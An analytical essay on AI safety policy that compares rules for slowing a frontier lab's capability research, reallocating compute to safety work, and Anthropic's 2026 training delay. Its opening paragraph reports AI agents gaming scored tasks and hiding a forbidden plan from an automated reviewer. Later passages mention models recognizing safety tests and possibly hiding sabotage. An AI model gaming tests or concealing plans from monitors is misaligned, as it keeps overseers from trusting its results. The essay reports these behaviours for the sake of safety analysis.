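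Agents have already cheated on problems with a clear score. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, some worked out hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether their score rose. Wen and colleagues had not foreseen any of the agents' tricks. Chen and colleagues later caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of the 39, the agent reran the same method hoping for a lucky score, but in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the automated reviewer. No confirmed cheat became a reported result. However, the reviewer ran on the same model as the agents, so it may have shared some of their blind spots.

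### A trillion tokens a day

Even when people can check the work, they need time to do it. In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, Lermen (2026) estimates how much text a large automated lab would produce. If 10,000 agents each generate about 1,000 tokens a second, they produce roughly a trillion tokens a day. A thousand full-time reviewers reading 250 words a minute could read about 100 million words a day, or about one ten-thousandth of the output. If the number of agents grows with the world's supply of AI compute, the fraction they can read falls to about a millionth within four years.

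Lermen cites Wen and colleagues as already running thousands of agents, but they ran nine. The estimate does not depend on that number, and a lab with a tenth as many agents would still overwhelm its reviewers. A stronger objection is that nobody needs to read everything. Managers do not read every line their staff write, and Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have spent finding them.

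Reviewers would therefore read summaries written by other AI systems. Lermen points out that those systems would have to be trustworthy, and building trustworthy AI is one of the goals of the research under review. He also expects people to check less carefully after the first few summaries prove accurate, as operators of other automated systems do.

In software development, human review can keep a large increase in code from producing a proportional increase in releases. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Those who used all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to autonomous agents, made 180% more commits (saved sets of code changes). They worked on 50% more projects but made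 only 30% more software releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to later stages, such as reviewing and releasing the code, that still depend on people.

Their estimates imply an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, so one is a poor replacement for the other. If safety research worked the same way, with equal weight on both, its output would be:

output = (½ × agents' work⁻³ + ½ × people's work⁻³)^(−1/3)

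Both inputs start at 1. Tarn's shift multiplies the agents' work by six but leaves the number of human reviewers unchanged, so output rises by only 26%. Adding still more agents would make almost no difference. At that rate, Tarn would need about 23 months, instead of five weeks, to gain as much as it would from a six-month pause. The pause does better here because it gives the reviewers more time too.

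The equal weights are illustrative, and Demirer and colleagues warn that their numbers may not apply outside software. The limit will also loosen as AI systems do more of the reviewing. But the range from five weeks to almost two years shows how much the value of extra labor depends on whether people remain the bottleneck.

### Work that more agents cannot speed up

Tarn's shift moves agents but no experiment chips, so six times as many safety agents would share the same 4,000 chips. Carlsmith observes that alignment experiments often need less compute than capability experiments, which would ease the shortage. An important exception is research into whether pre-training produces scheming models, which might require repeating large training runs with different methods. Tarn could move experiment chips as well, but more chips do not help when each experiment depends on the result of the last.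 Ten nine-day experiments run in sequence take 90 days regardless of the number of agents.

This could become a bigger problem as safety research turns to more serious failures. Chen and colleagues' agents could try hundreds of ideas because each training run lasted about half an hour. Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and a lab may need many runs of that length to observe them reliably. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that alignment will improve more slowly than capabilities.

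Parallel agents can also duplicate one another's ideas. When Wen and colleagues let nine agents choose their own directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches, and they made faster progress when each had a different starting direction. Chen and colleagues saw similar convergence, with 98% of the methods for reducing sycophancy using the same basic technique. But in their experiments, a wider range of ideas was not associated with better scores, and starting five agents from different human ideas did not help. Parallel search evidently works well when a benchmark can identify the best result. It is less promising when nobody can rank the results or knows about the failure yet. Wen and colleagues expect the main bottleneck to become designing tests that agents can optimize for without cheating or overfitting.

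### Keeping pace with capability research

Lermen thinks automation will speed up capability research much more than safety research. Capability researchers can measure progress with tests of coding or mathematics, and a model cannot fake a correct solution to a hard problem. On one coding benchmark, the best scores rose from about 20% to more than 85% in less than two years. Honesty and willingness to accept correction are harder to define, and a model that recognizes a safety test can behave well only for the test. Lermen cites Anthropic's evaluations of Mythos Preview, where probes of the model's internal activity found signs in 29% of transcripts that it recognized a test, though it mentioned this in only about 1%.

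Carlsmith accepts that alignment may be harder to evaluate but sees some reasons for optimism. Agents that cheat or flatter their supervisors also slow down capability research, so companies have a commercial reason to fix these problems. Experiments on AI models are also quicker and easier to control than experiments in biology. Even so, a lab can try again if a flawed idea ruins a training run, but it may not get another chance if a flaw in a safety case leads it to deploy a dangerous model.

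A gap in speed matters even if automation helps both kinds of research. Suppose that without AI, Tarn would need 12 months to build its next model and 12 months to learn how to make it safe. Agents then make capability research five times as fast and safety research twice as fast. The model is ready in 2.4 months, but the safety work takes six. If Tarn halves its capability research, the model takes 4.8 months, and the safety work finishes in time if the transferred labor makes it another 25% faster. If agents instead make capability research ten times as fast, the same shift works only if the transferred labor makes safety research two and a half times as fast as it is with agents alone. Extra labor can therefore close a moderate gap but soon falls short as the gap grows, especially if people still have to review the results.

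### Why Carlsmith still wants restraint

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (March 2026), Carlsmith distinguishes three abilities that a society needs in order to develop AI safely. Safety progress is the ability to build more capable AI without causing a catastrophe. Risk evaluation is the ability to track and forecast how dangerous the next step would be. Capability restraint is the ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it.

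Extra labor contributes directly to safety progress and can also help with risk evaluation, for instance by finding evidence that a model is dangerous. But if that evidence shows that nobody yet knows how to make the next model safe, the lab still needs a way to avoid building it. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues that the amount of time available matters even if AI systems do most or all of the alignment research.

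Carlsmith values automated safety research partly because he doubts that countries will sustain long pauses. Human researchers are too few and too slow to keep up with automated capability research, so without AI's help they would need far more time than they are likely to get. Automating safety research reduces how much capability development must be restrained. He still considers it extremely dangerous to rush through a huge amount of automated safety research while capabilities are exploding.

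### When extra time is wasted

More time may not stand in for safety labor either, because a pause does little good if nobody can do useful safety research during it. This is why supporters of conditional pauses in 2023 wanted to wait for stronger models. felipecalerof (2026) argues more generally in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* that safety work is most valuable during certain critical windows, and that nobody can predict exactly when these will open. A pause that comes too early freezes development while extra safety work achieves little, and it delays finding out when the window will open. felipecalerof therefore prefers slowdown measures that a lab can tighten or loosen as it learns more.

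The argument for waiting to pause is stronger if better agents are coming soon. If a model due in six months would make each safety agent three times as productive, a one-year pause starting then would yield three times as much agent work as one starting today. Carlsmith expects that by the time AI could escape human control, it could also do alignment research as well as the best human experts. If so, labs would have useful automated researchers before the worst danger arrived, though perhaps only briefly. But a stronger model may also be better at hiding mistakes or sabotage, which would make its work harder to trust. The argument for waiting is also weaker now that current models can do some of the research.

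In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith estimates how much a delay must reduce AI risk to be worthwhile. About 0.75% of the world's people die each year, and he puts the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe unrelated to AI at about 0.1%. Even if safe superintelligence could eliminate both dangers, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. Carlsmith thinks safety research could easily achieve this for at least the first few years. But the risk has to keep falling to justify a longer delay, and a pause in which little research happens may not reduce it by even this small amount.

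A lab that halts capability research can waste much of the time it gains if it leaves its capability agents idle. If Tarn halts capability research for six months without changing its safety team, it gets 6,000 chip-months of agents' work on safety. If it also moves the agents on its 10,000 capability chips to safety, it gets 66,000. Human review might keep useful output from rising nearly elevenfold, but the reviewers would have the same six months in either case. For this reason, Carlsmith prefers forms of restraint that let automated alignment research continue.

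## How much catastrophe risk each rule leaves

Moving compute from capability research to safety research changes the risk of catastrophe in two ways. It makes models safer at each level of capability, but it also makes the lab spend longer at each level. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) combines both effects in one model and compares six rules for slowing a frontier lab. Gan's companion paper on compute allocation uses the same model to work out when a lab should do safety research and who should give up the compute for it.

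### How hazard adds up

The hazard is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. Adding up the hazard over a period gives the cumulative hazard H, and the probability of a catastrophe in that period is:

P = 1 − e^(−H)

A hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives a cumulative hazard, H, of 0.12 and a probability of catastrophe of about 11%. A probability of 75% corresponds to an H of about 1.39. Halving that H lowers the probability to 50%, and halving H again lowers the probability to 29%.

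Hazard comes from two sources, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished in 2014. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) describes state risk, which accumulates for as long as the world stays in a vulnerable condition, and step risk, which comes with a single dangerous event. In Gan's model, state hazard accrues each month a model is in use, because the model has more chances to act against its developers' intentions. Step hazard accrues with each gain in capability, because nobody yet knows how the stronger model will behave. The amount of step hazard depends on how far capability advances, regardless of speed.

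Slowing down therefore adds state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged. If Tarn takes 25 months instead of 18 to reach the same capability, its models have seven more months to escape control, but it still trains the same range of models.

Suppose that all hazard is state hazard and that Tarn at full speed faces a 75% probability of catastrophe, so H is 1.39. Tarn then shifts compute to safety research, which halves the average hazard but makes the period 40% longer. H falls to 1.39 × 0.5 × 1.4, or about 0.97, and the probability of catastrophe falls to about 62%. If the safety research had achieved nothing, the longer period would have raised H to 1.94 and the probability to 86%. To break even, Tarn has to cut the average hazard by about 29%.

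If half of the original hazard were step hazard, which comes from creating new models, only the other half would grow with time. The same shift would lower the probability of catastrophe to about 56%. So a slowdown is safer when most of the danger comes from creating new models than when it comes from running existing ones.

State hazard can be a reason to speed up. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) summarizes a model by Leopold Aschenbrenner in which faster economic growth raises the danger in each year but can lower the total, because society spends fewer years at risk before it is rich enough to invest heavily in safety. For an AI lab, the argument works only if the danger falls once the lab reaches its goal.

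### The model and its assumptions

Gan measures capability on a scale that runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at its end. The first equation gives the speed of progress:

pace = research ability of the current model × √(compute for capability research)

Quadrupling the compute doubles the pace. The models' research ability rises tenfold over the takeoff period.

Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which protects against every later model:

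hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × pace) × e^(−S)

At the usual safety share of 5%, a month of research removes 8.3% of all later hazard. A larger share speeds up learning by a factor of:

½ + ½ × √(safety share ÷ 5%)

Half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, because a lab also learns by studying the models it has deployed. The other half has diminishing returns, so even a lab that moved all its compute to safety research would learn only 2.74 times as fast.

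In the last equation, the value customers receive each month is the square root of model quality times customer compute. Quality rises tenfold over the period. Because of the square root, each further chip taken from customers reduces the value they receive by more than the one before.

The baseline uses Tarn's starting division of compute (50% capability research, 5% safety research, 45% customers), a stock of chips that doubles every six months, and an 18-month takeoff. Capability rises slowly for a year and then very fast, so the lab covers the upper half of the capability scale in the last three months. Three quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in those three months. The hazard rises from below 0.005 a month to 1.2 a month. At that final rate, the chance of a catastrophe within a month would be about 70%.

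The risk figures are judgments that Gan takes from the AI Futures Project. They include the 75% probability of catastrophe at full speed and a 40% probability if outside assessors required safety cases. Other estimates are lower. The forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance that misaligned AI takes over by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5% to 10%.

Nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the hazard. Gan infers it by treating the safety-case rule as a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff and calculating how productive research must be for the pause to cut the risk from 75% to 40%. This gives the 8.3% a month. The inferred productivity would be about 30% lower if the pause cut the risk only to 50%, and about 36% higher if it cut the risk to 30%. Gan also assumes that the lab obeys the rule and that the danger ends with the takeoff period, perhaps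 because a very capable AI still under control can help align its successors.

### Six rules compared

A rule that delays the leading lab too long lets a rival overtake it. The AI Futures Project estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader's progress stopped. Gan therefore sets each rule so that the most delayed capability arrives about 12 months late, except for the safety floor, which causes no delay. The last column repeats the comparison for safety research that is a quarter as productive.

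| Rule | What the lab does | Longest delay | Risk left | Risk left with weak safety research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 50% capability research, 5% safety, 45% customers | None | 75% | 75% |
| Compute floors | 7.7% capability research, 25% safety, the rest for customers | 12 months | 16% | 60% |
| Pause with safety research | Halts capability research for a year and moves its compute to safety | 12 months | 20% | 54% |
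| Safety floor | Raises safety to 25% with compute from customers | None | 46% | 68% |
| Pause for customers | Moves all research compute to customers for a year | 12 months | 63% | 69% |
| Risk ceiling | Slows down whenever the monthly hazard would exceed a limit | 12 months | 65% | Over 99% |
| Waiting period | Capability research uses models 21 months old | 12 months | 68% | 87% |

The two pauses last equally long, but the catastrophe risk is 20% if the lab moves the freed compute to safety research and 63% if it gives that compute to customers. Most of a pause's value in this model comes from the safety research that the lab does during it, as Carlsmith and Amodei also argue.

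Compute floors leave slightly less catastrophe risk than the pause with safety research, although they never stop capability research. They keep the safety share at five times its usual level for the whole takeoff period, which lasts 30 months under this rule. Customers' share of compute rises from 45% to about 67%, so the main downside for them is a longer wait for better models.

The safety floor leaves less risk than either the ceiling or the waiting period, and it delays nothing. But customers get 25% of compute instead of 45%, so they lose about a quarter of the value they would have received during the takeoff period.

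The risk ceiling does badly because it takes effect late, like Westover's driver who plans to brake near the edge of the cliff. Gan sets the ceiling at about 1.6% a month for each of three companies, or 0.049 a month in total. Full-speed development stays below that level for the first 13 months, so the lab does no extra safety research in that time, and H reaches about 0.20. The lab then spends nearly 17 months at the ceiling, which adds about 0.83. The total of 1.04 gives a 65% probability of catastrophe.

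### Fixing the dates or fixing the danger

A rule that fixes how a lab divides its compute also fixes when each capability arrives. In the model, the pace of capability progress depends on capability compute and on the AI doing the research, not on safety knowledge. Tarn's reallocation schedule is a rule of this kind, because its steps depend only on what Tarn's models can do. Those models would reach each milestone on the same date whether Tarn's safety research succeeded or failed, and only the probability of catastrophe would differ.

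A ceiling instead fixes the monthly hazard, so the lab has to wait longer if safety research goes badly. The ceiling in the table causes 12 months of delay at the productivity Gan infers, 25 months at half that productivity and 52 months at a quarter of it. A conditional pause that lasts until safeguards work likewise limits risk but not delay, so the lab cannot know in advance how long it will have to stop.

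A government can promise to limit both danger and delay only if safety research is productive enough. Without any safety knowledge, just running the final model would carry a hazard about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve the hazard about 5.8 times. Each halving takes 2.9 months if the lab uses all its compute for safety research, and the whole reduction takes at least 17.2 months. The lab has 30 months, the original 18 plus a year of delay. If research were less than about 57% as productive as Gan infers, even 30 months would be too short, and no rule could keep both promises.

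Gan constructs a plan that comes close to this limit. For the first year, the lab uses all its compute for safety research, and its models do not get stronger. It then follows the original development path a year late. By then its compute has quadrupled, so the same capability research takes 12.5% of its chips instead of 50%, leaving 87.5% for safety research.

This plan keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as Gan infers. It leaves an 8% probability of catastrophe at that minimum and 2% at the inferred productivity. Between 57% and 69%, it is unknown whether any plan can keep both promises.

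Under this plan, customers get nothing for 30 months. They lose only 13% of the service's value over five years, because the lab later serves them with far more compute, but a real company would first have to survive two and a half years without revenue. The plan becomes more practical if the government can be confident that safety research is as productive as Gan infers. The lab could then learn for only 7.5 months and afterwards give about 39% of its compute to customers, 40% to safety research and 21% to capability research. Customers would lose about half of the service's value over two years but only 4.1% over five. The probability of catastrophe would be 8%.

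The learning plan and the ceiling rule in the table stay within the same monthly ceiling, but at the inferred productivity the learning plan leaves a 2% risk of catastrophe and the ceiling rule leaves 65%. A monthly limit is therefore a poor guide to the total risk. A lab that stayed exactly at this ceiling for 30 months would accumulate a 77% risk. Even with the AI Futures Project's example limit of 1% a month for each company, three companies could together accumulate a 59% risk in that time. Gan notes that a budget for cumulative hazard would limit the probability directly, although it would have the same problem with deadlines.

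### How the ranking changes with the productivity of safety research

When safety research is a quarter as productive, the pause with safety research becomes less risky than the compute floors, and the ceiling and the waiting period become riskier than full speed. The ceiling does badly because the lab has to make it very loose to finish only a year late, and then spends many months at a high hazard. With the original, stricter ceiling, the lab would take more than four years longer and still end with a 95% probability of catastrophe.

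These comparisons keep the risk at full speed at 75%, so assuming weaker safety research also means assuming less dangerous models. Gan also tests weaker research with equally dangerous models. At half the research productivity, the risk at full speed is then 93.5%, and the original ceiling lowers it to 88% after almost 33 months of delay. Under the first assumption, the same ceiling raises the risk from 75% to 82%. Whether the ceiling raises or lowers the risk therefore depends on an assumption that nobody can currently check, but the ceiling misses the one-year deadline either way.

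The rules differ most clearly when safety research achieves nothing. Compute floors then raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the lab spends longer at every level of capability. The waiting period raises it by 16.8 points, because it adds time near the end, when the models are most dangerous. A safety floor wastes customers' compute but leaves the risk unchanged.

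An early pause still lowers the risk by almost 5 points even in this case. The lab waits while its model is weak and has more chips when it resumes, so it passes through the dangerous levels faster. A 12-month pause that starts in month 15 raises the risk by 7.7 points. The faster catch-up could cancel the early pause's benefit if rapid progress is more dangerous for each unit of capability gained. Critics of halting only training runs raise the same concern about an overhang.

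More productive safety research favors the ceiling, because a late slowdown works well when the lab can learn quickly at that stage. In the baseline, better AI models speed up capability research tenfold but don't speed up safety research at all, which is a pessimistic assumption about automated safety researchers. If safety research instead became three times as productive by the end of the takeoff period, the ceiling would leave a 10% risk of catastrophe and the floors about 12%. If better models didn't help safety research but its output grew with the number of chips it used, the ceiling would leave about 1% and the floors 4%. In both cases, each rule still delays the lab by at most a year.

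The ceiling is also sensitive to safety research that advances capabilities. When Gan assumes that a fifth of safety compute has this effect and keeps the same one-year limit on delay, compute floors still leave 16%, but the ceiling leaves 99%. The disagreements about how to classify mixed research therefore matter more for a lab that moves its compute to safety work only when the danger is already high.

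Compute floors lower the risk by at least 15 percentage points in all ten versions of the technology that Gan tests, and the pause with safety research lowers it by at least 20. The ceiling's effect ranges from a 24-point increase in risk to a 74-point decrease. Someone who doesn't know the productivity of safety research therefore has a good reason to prefer a rule that moves compute to it early.

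### When to do the safety research

Pausing for a month brings a benefit and a cost. The lab learns something that lowers all the hazard still ahead, but its current model stays in use for another month. If the lab afterwards continues as it would have done, the net saving in cumulative hazard is approximately:

saving = knowledge gained in the month × hazard still ahead − hazard of the current model

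At the start of the takeoff period, a month of waiting gives a net risk reduction of 0.086 × 1.39 − 0.002, or about 0.117, because the current model is still fairly safe and almost all the danger lies ahead. Both conditions no longer hold as well later on, and from month 15.9 a month of waiting adds more risk than it removes. If the lab moves its capability compute to safety research during the pause, the reduction is 0.255 at the start and remains positive until month 16.7.

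Early safety research also takes less value from customers, because the lab has fewer chips then and its models are less useful. Gan examines a lab that keeps its capability research at 50% of compute and takes all its extra safety compute from customers. Customers may lose at most 11.5% of the value they would have received during the takeoff period, or about two months of average service. Within that limit, a lab that keeps its safety share constant throughout the period can set it at 14.8% instead of 5%, which lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 58%.

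If the lab can vary the share of all compute it uses for safety research, the probability of catastrophe falls to 51% for the same loss to customers. The best plan starts with a share of more than a third and lowers it in steps until it is back at 5% halfway up the capability scale. Every capability still arrives on its original date. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the same approach reduces it to 14%.

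Tarn's schedule does the opposite, because its safety share rises as its models get stronger. If Tarn takes its first step, to 15% safety and 40% capability research, at the start of the takeoff period, the equations give a probability of catastrophe of about 53%. Taking the second step, to 30% safety and 25% capability research, halfway up the capability scale lowers the probability by less than one further percentage point. More than 16 months have passed by then, so the extra research has little time to help, and the slower pace keeps Tarn longer at the most dangerous levels. If Tarn had gone straight to the second step at the start, the probability would be about 29%, with a delay of four months.

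This result conflicts with the AI Futures Project's plan to start with a small safety share and raise it later, and with its view that extra time is worth more when models are stronger. Which is right depends on whether better models make safety research more productive and whether lessons from weak models still apply to strong ones.

Gan considers a 12-month pause in which the lab moves its capability compute to safety research. If productivity triples over the takeoff period, pausing at the very start remains best. If half of what the lab learns becomes useless by the end, the best starting time moves only to month 2. If both are true, it moves to month 9, but pausing then leaves a 27% risk of catastrophe, only slightly less than the 30% left by pausing immediately.

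For research paid for by customers, Gan finds that productivity would have to rise more than about threefold across the takeoff period before the lab should increase safety compute relative to customer compute. This assumes that the lessons keep their value and that adding chips does not make safety research more productive. A threefold rise is modest compared with the tenfold rise the model assumes for capability research, so the case for starting early depends heavily on whether AI helps safety research much less than it helps capability research.

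Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, instead favors moving quickly to human-level AI under many assumptions, then pausing briefly before full deployment. Bostrom asks what is best for people alive today, who would otherwise die of other causes, so he counts every year of delay as a loss. Gan counts only the risk from AI and the service that customers lose. Bostrom also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

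A risk ceiling can rule out the best time to pause. If productivity triples and half of the early knowledge is lost, no 12-month pause meets the ceiling in the table, whenever it starts. With a ceiling about three times as high, the pause must begin between months 13.5 and 15.8. A lab that pauses earlier has not learned enough to protect its final models, and one that waits longer for better AI researchers has already exceeded the ceiling.

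### Who should give up the compute

A lab can take extra safety compute from customers or from capability research. Gan compares the two by how much hazard each removes for the same loss to customers. Taking compute from capability research removes about 25% more hazard per chip moved, because the lab also gains time to learn before each new capability arrives. Each percentage point moved this way delays the end of the takeoff period by 0.11 months, or about three days.

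That delay also hurts customers, who wait longer for better models and for the chips that the lab no longer needs for capability research once it reaches the end of the scale. If those chips could serve customers immediately, the customer share of compute would jump from 45% to 95%. Customers would lose a lot if such a large increase were delayed, so the lab should take its extra safety compute from them instead of from capability research. If the freed chips could not serve customers, they would lose little from the delay, and the lab should take compute from capability research as well. In the baseline, the threshold between these two choices is a customer share of 63.5% after the takeoff period.

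Anthropic's filing with US regulators contains evidence for both cases. The company calls its compute interchangeable, but warns that if its needs change, it may be left with infrastructure poorly suited to them.

Who pays matters little for a modest plan but a lot for an ambitious one. The table gives the probability of catastrophe under the best plan Gan found for each limit on customers' losses.

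| Largest loss of service value during takeoff | Only customers pay | Capability research may pay too, and freed chips can serve customers | Capability research may pay too, and freed chips cannot serve customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 51.0% | 51.0% | 50.1% |
| 34.5% | 36.0% | 33.9% | 28.2% |
| 69.1% | 30.0% | 21.1% | 14.5% |

With a small budget, a lab gets nearly all the available benefit without slowing capability research. As the budget grows, customers have less compute left, and each further cut to their share sacrifices more value. Above a limit of about 30%, taking additional safety compute from capability research sacrifices less than taking it from customers, even if all the freed chips could serve customers. The best plans then cut capability research mostly at the start, when waiting adds little danger and the delay gives safety research more time before every later capability.

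Where the compute for extra safety research should come from also depends on how much of its compute the lab already uses for capability research. If that share is above 64%, cutting it causes so little delay that the compute should always come from capability research. If it is below 42%, the compute should come from serving customers, even when customers could not use the freed chips. At least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 did not serve paying customers, so Gan concludes that the company should slow its capability work to make room for extra safety research. However, the 73% includes free users and internal use, so the research share could be below 64%. OpenAI's estimated share of compute spending on research and development was about three quarters in 2024, above that level, and about half in 2025, below it.

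The case for taking compute from customers is stronger if safety research is less productive. At a tenth of the inferred productivity, taking compute from customers reduces catastrophe risk more than slowing capability research to free the same amount, because slowing it adds months of exposure that outweigh what the lab learns in them. The lab should then keep capability research at full speed, even if the chips freed by slowing it could never serve customers.

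## Which promise is easier to adopt and to keep

A rule lowers the risk only if a company adopts it and keeps obeying it once that becomes a burden. A reallocation schedule burdens Tarn from the first step, when capability research loses 10,000 of its 50,000 chips. A conditional pause requires little of Tarn when Tarn announces it, apart from testing and preparing safeguards, and most of the burden comes when the trigger occurs.

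As one would expect, companies have so far promised pauses more readily than shares of compute. Anthropic published the first framework tying safeguards to dangerous capabilities in September 2023. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks, although such a framework need not include a firm promise to halt. Few companies have promised a fixed share of their compute to safety research. The best-known case is OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20%.

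### What a company gives up

Neither policy has to reduce Tarn's revenue immediately, because Tarn's schedule and a halt to training both leave its 45,000 customer chips alone. Revenue falls later if customers leave for a rival's better model. A pause that also blocks releases is harsher, because Tarn has already paid to train a model it cannot sell.

Anthropic gives competition as its main reason for not promising more. How long a lab can go slower without losing first place depends on its lead:

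months until a rival catches up = lead in months ÷ (1 − pace)

Suppose Tarn is two months ahead of a rival that moves at the same pace. The rival catches up in two months if Tarn halts everything, and in four if Tarn halves its overall pace. If Tarn only moves half of its capability agents to safety, it keeps about 79% of its pace by Greenblatt's formula and stays ahead for nine and a half months. If Anthropic's lead is under a month, as CA23 expects, Anthropic would have less than half as long in each case.

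A schedule therefore gives Tarn time to watch its rivals and reverse course before they overtake it. This makes the promise easier for a board to accept, but it also gives the board many chances to back out.

Caution can also benefit a company, especially in hiring. In his November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. After a few recruits do so, he writes, the other companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He calls this a race to the top and argues that it works best when the most careful company is also in the lead.

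In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that Amodei admits a company can influence its rivals from second place. If so, a company that loses first place gives up less influence than Anthropic's strategy suggests. Mowshowitz also worries that some candidates praise a practice mainly because they think Anthropic wants to hear it.

### What Anthropic accepted in November 2026

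Amodei published the essay on November 30, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. In it, he announced that Anthropic will, as an experiment, wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable.

Anthropic had also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). The company wanted to improve its alignment work and the security of the model's weights, and Amodei stresses that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will extend the delay if safety progress by January is unsatisfactory, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced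 AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company has also paused the general release of new advanced models.

The training delay partly resembles a conditional pause because it stops one activity until security and alignment improve. But the passage gives no test for whether they have improved enough, and Anthropic decides when to resume.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was "safety-washing", since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and planned to use its chips for post-training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause that had been announced so publicly. Outsiders cannot settle the question from an essay, but regular compute disclosures could help by showing whether capability research used fewer chips in December.

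A third commenter, RogerDearnaley, reads the essay as also announcing that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. That would be a shift of human research labor, but RogerDearnaley doesn't say how many researchers are moving, so the shift can't be compared with the size of the company's research staff.

Investors did not seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, closing at $106.45, ABC News reports. The company had just raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, so it had a lot to lose from a bad reaction. But the rise is weak evidence about how investors would react to a year-long halt, because a share price can rise in one day for many reasons, and investors may have thought this delay too short to hurt.

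### Objections that this is too little

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) finds the 14-day wait so inadequate that he is almost speechless. He assumes that six more generations of Claude would bring AI to the point where Anthropic could no longer stop it. Six 14-day waits would delay that point by 84 days.

That estimate is generous because it assumes no progress during each wait. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) applied the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model to the wait and found that it would delay superintelligence by only 37 days, because the lab's previous model keeps doing research in the meantime. A 60-day wait, the shortest Amodei proposes for a law, would delay it by 126 days.

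In September, Amodei argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but 126 days is about a third of a year. If longer waits added delay at the same rate, a full year of delay would require a wait of about 174 days. The true figure is probably higher because each day of waiting adds less delay in the 60-day case than in the 14-day case.

Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, is less critical of the 14-day wait, calling its effect "non-negligible" and the practice useful, but wants a longer one. The larger disagreement is about how much time safety research needs. Amodei believes that the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland expects that this would require many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China, and notes that the essay rarely mentions international coordination. On that view, no promise a single company could realistically keep would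 be enough.

Häggström also objects that Anthropic won't adopt the 60 to 90 day wait unless its competitors have to do the same. He thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do. He supports a position called "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness" (SURA).

RogerDearnaley defends Anthropic's decision to keep building as a bet. Suppose AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic builds it quickly, and only 60% if a rival does. Stopping alone lowers the chance by 20 points, unless it persuades others to stop too. If a general slowdown would raise the chance to 95%, a unilateral stop is worthwhile only if it is more than 57% likely to bring one about. But if rivals are nearly as careful as Anthropic, with a 75% chance of success, the stop only has to be more than 25% likely to persuade them. The argument for continuing therefore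 depends heavily on Anthropic's belief that it is much safer than its competitors, which it has an obvious interest in holding.

### Putting the promise into law

A law that binds every US lab removes much of the competitive disadvantage of slowing down. Amodei proposes five principles for such a law. The first three would require companies to assess the risks whenever they start training or internally deploying a new frontier model, submit to testing by the government or licensed outsiders, and give embedded evaluators roughly the same access as an employee.

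The fourth principle is the waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend substantially. Under the fifth, the government could block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds if safety and security had not improved to match. This amounts to a conditional pause in which someone outside the company judges whether the conditions are met. Lifland would rather limit the compute for AI research, because officials would have to make contested judgments about which models to block, but still wants the government to have the power to block models because the alternative is trusting companies to weigh the public's interest against their own.

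Amodei wants federal law mainly to set minimum standards, with states free to go further in most areas, and would leave companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness even if they comply. Mowshowitz strongly agrees on both points. But in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) discusses a leaked draft bill from Anthropic's earlier lobbying that would have overridden so much state law that he was unsure it was better than no bill.

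The chance of passing any such law changed during the autumn. In September, Basu (2026) judged in *Washington's AI paralysis* that federal consensus on AI regulation was almost unimaginable that year. By the end of November, Lotz (2026) reported growing calls for restrictions ahead of a shift in the balance of power in Washington, in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

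Leicht expects the US government to try to slow AI soon, because of either the speed of progress or further incidents. If nobody has prepared a careful method, Leicht fears that politicians will use a crude one, such as shutting down a lab or two, or telling chief executives that AI may no longer improve itself. Supporters of fast progress have a reason to accept a moderate slowdown now, because it makes a severe crackdown less likely.

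Limits on research compute appeal to an unusually broad range of people. Leicht notes that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has suggested moving more of the company's compute from research to serving customers. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has expressed doubts about letting AI improve itself, and this also fits a policy of devoting more resources to products. Cynics might add that Meta would give up less than its rivals because it is better at deploying products than at making research breakthroughs.

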